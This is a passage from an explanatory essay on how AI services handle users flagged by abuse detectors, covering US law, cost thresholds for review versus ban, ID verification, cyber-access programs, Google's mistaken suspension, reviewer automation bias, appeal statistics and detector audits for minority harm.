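These duties are also easier to apply to posts than to profiles. A platform that suspended someone for a rare profile would have to explain which content broke which term, and it might be unable to. Some of the duties may not apply to AI assistants. The right to complain, for example, applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and an assistant does not do that in a private conversation.

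### The United States

American law gives private companies much more freedom and mostly limits the government. The First Amendment stops the government, not companies, from punishing people for their opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed are protected expression. It sent the challenges to Texas and Florida laws back to lower courts without deciding how this principle applies to other services, such as private messaging. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, also protects companies from many lawsuits over removing material they consider objectionable.

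A company that closed a user's account over their rare political views would usually not break federal law. A few local laws, such as the District of Columbia's, forbid businesses to discriminate by political affiliation, but these laws would not cover most unusual opinions. Federal law forbids intentional racial discrimination in contracts, so it would be difficult to use against a detector that flagged one ethnic group more often by accident.

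In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that government officials, who may not punish people for their views directly, also may not coerce private businesses into doing it. If an agency threatened an AI company into banning users with some minority viewpoint, those users could have a case against the agency, even though the company could have banned them on its own.

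Unusual but lawful behaviour can justify a brief investigation. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents stopped a man who had paid $2,100 in cash for plane tickets, flown from Honolulu to Miami for two days in July, and checked no luggage. The Supreme Court accepted that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but held that together they justified a short stop. The agents relied on his actions and on facts with some connection to smuggling, so the case only weakly supports stopping people whose tastes are merely rare.

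A government flag that leads to nothing more is especially hard to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs said that the US Army's collection of information on civilians' political activities discouraged them from speaking, but they could not point to anything the Army had done to them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this discouragement alone was not enough of an injury to sue.

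## What should happen after a user is flagged?

Services have a lot of legal freedom in deciding what to do with a flagged user. The threshold between a review and a penalty in the Danish case can guide them, and it comes from comparing two expected losses.

Let p be the chance that a flagged user is malicious, C the cost of acting against an honest user, and L the cost of leaving a malicious user alone. Acting against everyone with the same flag costs (1 − p) × C per person on average, because it harms the honest ones. Doing nothing costs p × L. Acting is cheaper if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

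p > C / (C + L)

Suppose missing an abuser does 100 units of harm, banning an honest user does 50, and reviewing an honest user does 1. A ban is then justified if the probability that the flagged user is an abuser is above 50/150, or one third. A review is justified above 1/101, or about 1%. On the million-user service, 7.4% of the users the detector flagged were abusers, so its flag would justify a review but not a ban.

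The table applies these costs to 1,000 flagged users, of whom 74 are malicious. It assumes that reviewers recognize 80% of the malicious users and wrongly ban 2% of the honest ones.

| Response | Cost to honest users | Cost of missed abuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| Ban everyone flagged | 46,300 | 0 | 46,300 |
| Review everyone and ban those judged malicious | 1,852 | 1,480 | 3,332 |

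Review is clearly the best option here, but only because the reviewers are accurate. If they banned more than about 11% of the honest people they checked, review would be worse than doing nothing.

The formula also assumes that a ban stops the abuse. If half of the banned abusers opened new accounts, a ban would prevent only 50 units of harm on average, and the threshold for banning would rise to 50%. If the detector's likelihood ratio were about 4 instead of the assumed 80, only 0.4% of flagged users would be malicious, and even a review would not be worthwhile.

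The service sets these costs, at least implicitly, when it decides whom to ban. Most of the harm from a wrongful ban falls on the user, who may lose her work, while the service loses a customer. A missed abuser who makes the news can harm the service far more, so it has a reason to set C too low. Flagged users and the people whom abusers harm rarely have a say. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to their accounts, asks companies to give each appeal a real review and a real reason.

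### Waiting, reviewing and asking

The mildest response is to do nothing until a user does something harmful. Anthropic's published reasons for bans come close to this. *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the company's usage policy, breaches of its terms and accounts created in unsupported locations. Such a policy would not ban someone with rare preferences who never did any of these things. But any abusers whom an outlier score would have exposed earlier would have more time to harm people, and nobody knows how many victims there would be.

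A closer review does the user little harm if it ends quickly and she never hears of it, but it is still an intrusion, because her conversations may cover her health, marriage or religion. A service can limit the intrusion by having a model search for harmful requests first and showing staff only the relevant passages. The reviewer should look for harmful conduct instead of rereading the profile.

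Questioning a flagged user is useful when the service can check her answer. Google plans to let more people recover suspended accounts by SMS. If a service suspects that an account was stolen, it can check by sending a code to the owner's phone, though this won't help an owner who has lost her number. Asking a notary why she wants to know about identity documents is less informative, because an identity thief can give the same answer. Asking for reasons also pressures honest people to reveal private facts, such as an illness that explains a question about drugs.

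### Proof of identity

Anthropic requires some users to prove who they are. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying this applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026), the company presented the check as a way for flagged users to appeal instead of being banned outright. That is an improvement for honest users who have the required ID.

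Not everyone has the identification that companies require. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, physical, government-issued photo ID, and users may also have to take a live selfie. The company rejects digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so someone whose wallet was stolen could fail with a genuine temporary replacement. Users who fail can try several times and then contact the company. OpenAI also asks some users for identification and, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, can make no exceptions.

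Other people have documents but have good reasons not to show them. Persona, an outside company that also checks ages for OpenAI, holds the images for Anthropic. Anthropic says it shares them with nobody else unless the law requires it. That exception may be the main reason a dissident, or an immigrant without legal status, refuses to show documents. If such users abandon their accounts, the service may treat their refusal as a sign of guilt.

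An identity check can make it harder for a banned person to return under another name. But it can't establish a person's intent, so a fraudster with a valid passport will pass. Neither company appears to have published how many honest users give up on the check or fail it.

### Verified access to one capability

A service can also restrict the dangerous capability and leave the rest of the account alone. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity, where the same skill can help someone repair a system or break into it. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. Anyone can still use those models for some defensive tasks, such as finding weaknesses in their own code.

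Claude Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams to the Cyber Verification Program and biologists to a similar program for the life sciences. Applicants to the cyber program must identify themselves and their organization, describe their security work, and attest that they have certain security controls. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a target of seven business days for a reply.

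Anthropic's program has three tiers: Defense Access for work such as analysing malware, Red Team Access for authorized attacks that test systems, and Specialized Access for work such as testing critical infrastructure. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and need a paid plan. Anthropic and the US government together review every organization seeking Specialized Access. Approved users must still follow the usage policy, and generally must let Anthropic retain data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access.

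This approach has a big advantage over outlier detection because it applies the same default block to everyone. Nobody loses access for having unusual tastes, and a penetration tester has to explain her work only once.

The burden shifts to people who can't prove they are professionals. A self-taught researcher may do the same work as a security firm but can't apply for the Red Team tier. Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organization operates in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions may be sensible, but an honest applicant has little control over the legal environment of the country she works in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

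Verification can also fail for no apparent reason. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described being refused access to OpenAI's equivalent program after passing its identity check. According to the post, support staff had no way to escalate the case, and Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. This single account doesn't show how common such failures are.

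### Google's mistaken suspension

Suspension is the most severe of these responses, and how much it harms the user depends on what else the account controls. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, had demanded an identity check, and that he lost the account while trying to complete the check. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI.

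Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI use. It blamed automated systems that look for hijacked or abusive accounts. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Noah attributed the suspension to activating a trial after leaving the account inactive for a long time. If so, Google's systems treated unusual but harmless behaviour as a sign of abuse.

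The notice he received instead said that the account appeared to have been used with several others to break Google's rules, and that a bot might have created it. An honest user who got that notice would try to prove she was not running a network of accounts, and might not think to mention the trial.

Google restored the account within a day and promised to use SMS verification more widely. It also promised to try to reduce false positives, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). Google rewrote Antigravity's terms as well. Under the new version, which Sharma (2026) quotes in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, violations may lead to suspension from Antigravity, with a path to appeal, but will not affect the wider Google account.

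The new terms greatly reduce the harm done by a mistaken finding that someone misused Antigravity. This lowers C in the formula, so a weaker signal can justify suspending access to the tool. But Google says Noah had not been suspended for misusing Antigravity, so the new terms would not have saved his account, though the SMS checks might have.

Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google froze his payments account over a phone payment for fried chicken, which stopped his advertising and YouTube income. A single value of C can't represent the harm of a suspension, because one person may lose a spare account and another their income. Sharma also notes that Noah had a viral post and contact with someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form.

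### Will reviewers overrule the machine?

Human review protects honest users only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the flag. People often rely too much on automated advice, which is called *automation bias*. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 Americans checked carbon emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark the error. Paying bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

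Many review systems could easily encourage moderators to confirm flags, for example by letting them confirm a flag with one click but requiring a written explanation to clear a user. A service could require an explanation for both decisions, or only for a penalty.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while those who favoured automation relied on it too heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of a system's performance. For a detector with a precision of 7.4%, that would mean telling reviewers that more than nine in ten flagged users are honest.

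The evidence on automation bias is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Studies of experts doing their usual work found little or none, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Experienced abuse investigators may therefore do better than Beck and colleagues' participants, but moderators who must clear a case every minute may not, since they too have a reason to hurry. The survey also suggests that people are more prone to the bias when making predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Reviewers may therefore be more prone to it when judging whether an eccentric user will someday cause harm than when judging whether she has asked for working malware.

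### What appeals achieve

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions with platforms, which overturned about 30% of them, according to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers sites including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives results for April 2025 to March 2026.

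| Reviewer | Decisions reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms in the EU, on internal appeal | 165 million moderation decisions | about 30% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 398,000 appeals against bans | about 11% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |

These rates cover only contested decisions and don't show which reviewer is fairest. A low rate can mean that the original decisions were good or that the company defends its mistakes.

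Anthropic's record is hard to interpret for the same reason. *No AI Lockout* quotes the company's figures for the second half of 2025, when it granted about 1,700 of 52,000 appeals, or 3.3%. People appealed about 3.5% of bans in both that period and the next, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to correct them.

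An appeal can't work if the reviewer never sees the evidence. By March 2026, people had sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were eligible. For each eligible case, the Centre asked the platform for the last piece of content that had supposedly broken the rules, but in the vast majority the platform didn't supply it. When this happens, the Centre decides in the user's favour by default, but its decisions aren't binding, and many of these users remained frustrated. The 35% figure may also be unrepresentative, since platforms might find it easier to produce evidence in their strongest cases.

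The latest figures suggest limited progress. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says that the centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review between October 2025 and September 2026, including decisions to leave harmful posts up. The centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google and received two.

A user suspended over a rare profile could not ask to see the offending post, because there would be none. A service can avoid this by penalizing users only for identifiable conduct and telling them what it was.

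Appeals should also be decided quickly. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a case, which is a long time for someone who earns a living through her account. Letting banned users export their data reduces the harm while they wait. Anthropic allows this, although it may restrict what they can download depending on the violation.

### Testing for harm to minorities

To find out whether its detector harms minorities, an operator should check a random sample of users it did not flag, because appeals alone are not enough.

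In the million-user service described earlier, the minority makes up 5% of honest users but receives a quarter of the mistaken flags. Staff could review a random sample of 1,000 unflagged users and about 216 flagged users, about 200 of whom would turn out to be honest. They should do this without knowing who was flagged, so that the flag can't influence them. On average, the minority would make up about 25% of the wrongly flagged users and 5% of the unflagged ones. Chance could easily move the first figure to 19% or 31%, but it would not explain the gap between 25% and 5%.

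Staff would learn little from the same sample about the abusers the detector misses. Only about 200 of the 989,210 unflagged users are malicious, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Staff would have to review about 50,000 to find ten.

The comparison also requires knowing which users belong to the minority. The operator could ask people in both samples which group they belong to, make answering optional, and keep the answers from the staff who decide on penalties. People who fear being identified may decline, so the operator should report how many answered and not assume the rest belong to the majority.

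Trials with volunteers can help estimate how often a detector flags honest minority users. An operator could recruit people through disability organizations, religious communities or groups of dialect speakers, and ask them to use the service normally for a month while the detector scores them without any consequences. If the true false positive rate is 5%, 300 honest volunteers would produce about 15 flags. If none of the 300 is flagged, the rate is probably below 1%. Volunteers may be more careful than usual or less worried about surveillance than others in their group, so a good result would not prove that the detector is safe.

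The trial should also measure what happens to users after they are flagged. Suppose that 5% of wrongly flagged majority users lose their accounts because they can't complete an identity check, compared with 20% of wrongly flagged minority users. Honest minority users are already about six times as likely to be flagged, so they would be about 25 times as likely as honest majority users to lose their accounts. An audit that counted only wrongful flags would miss most of that difference.
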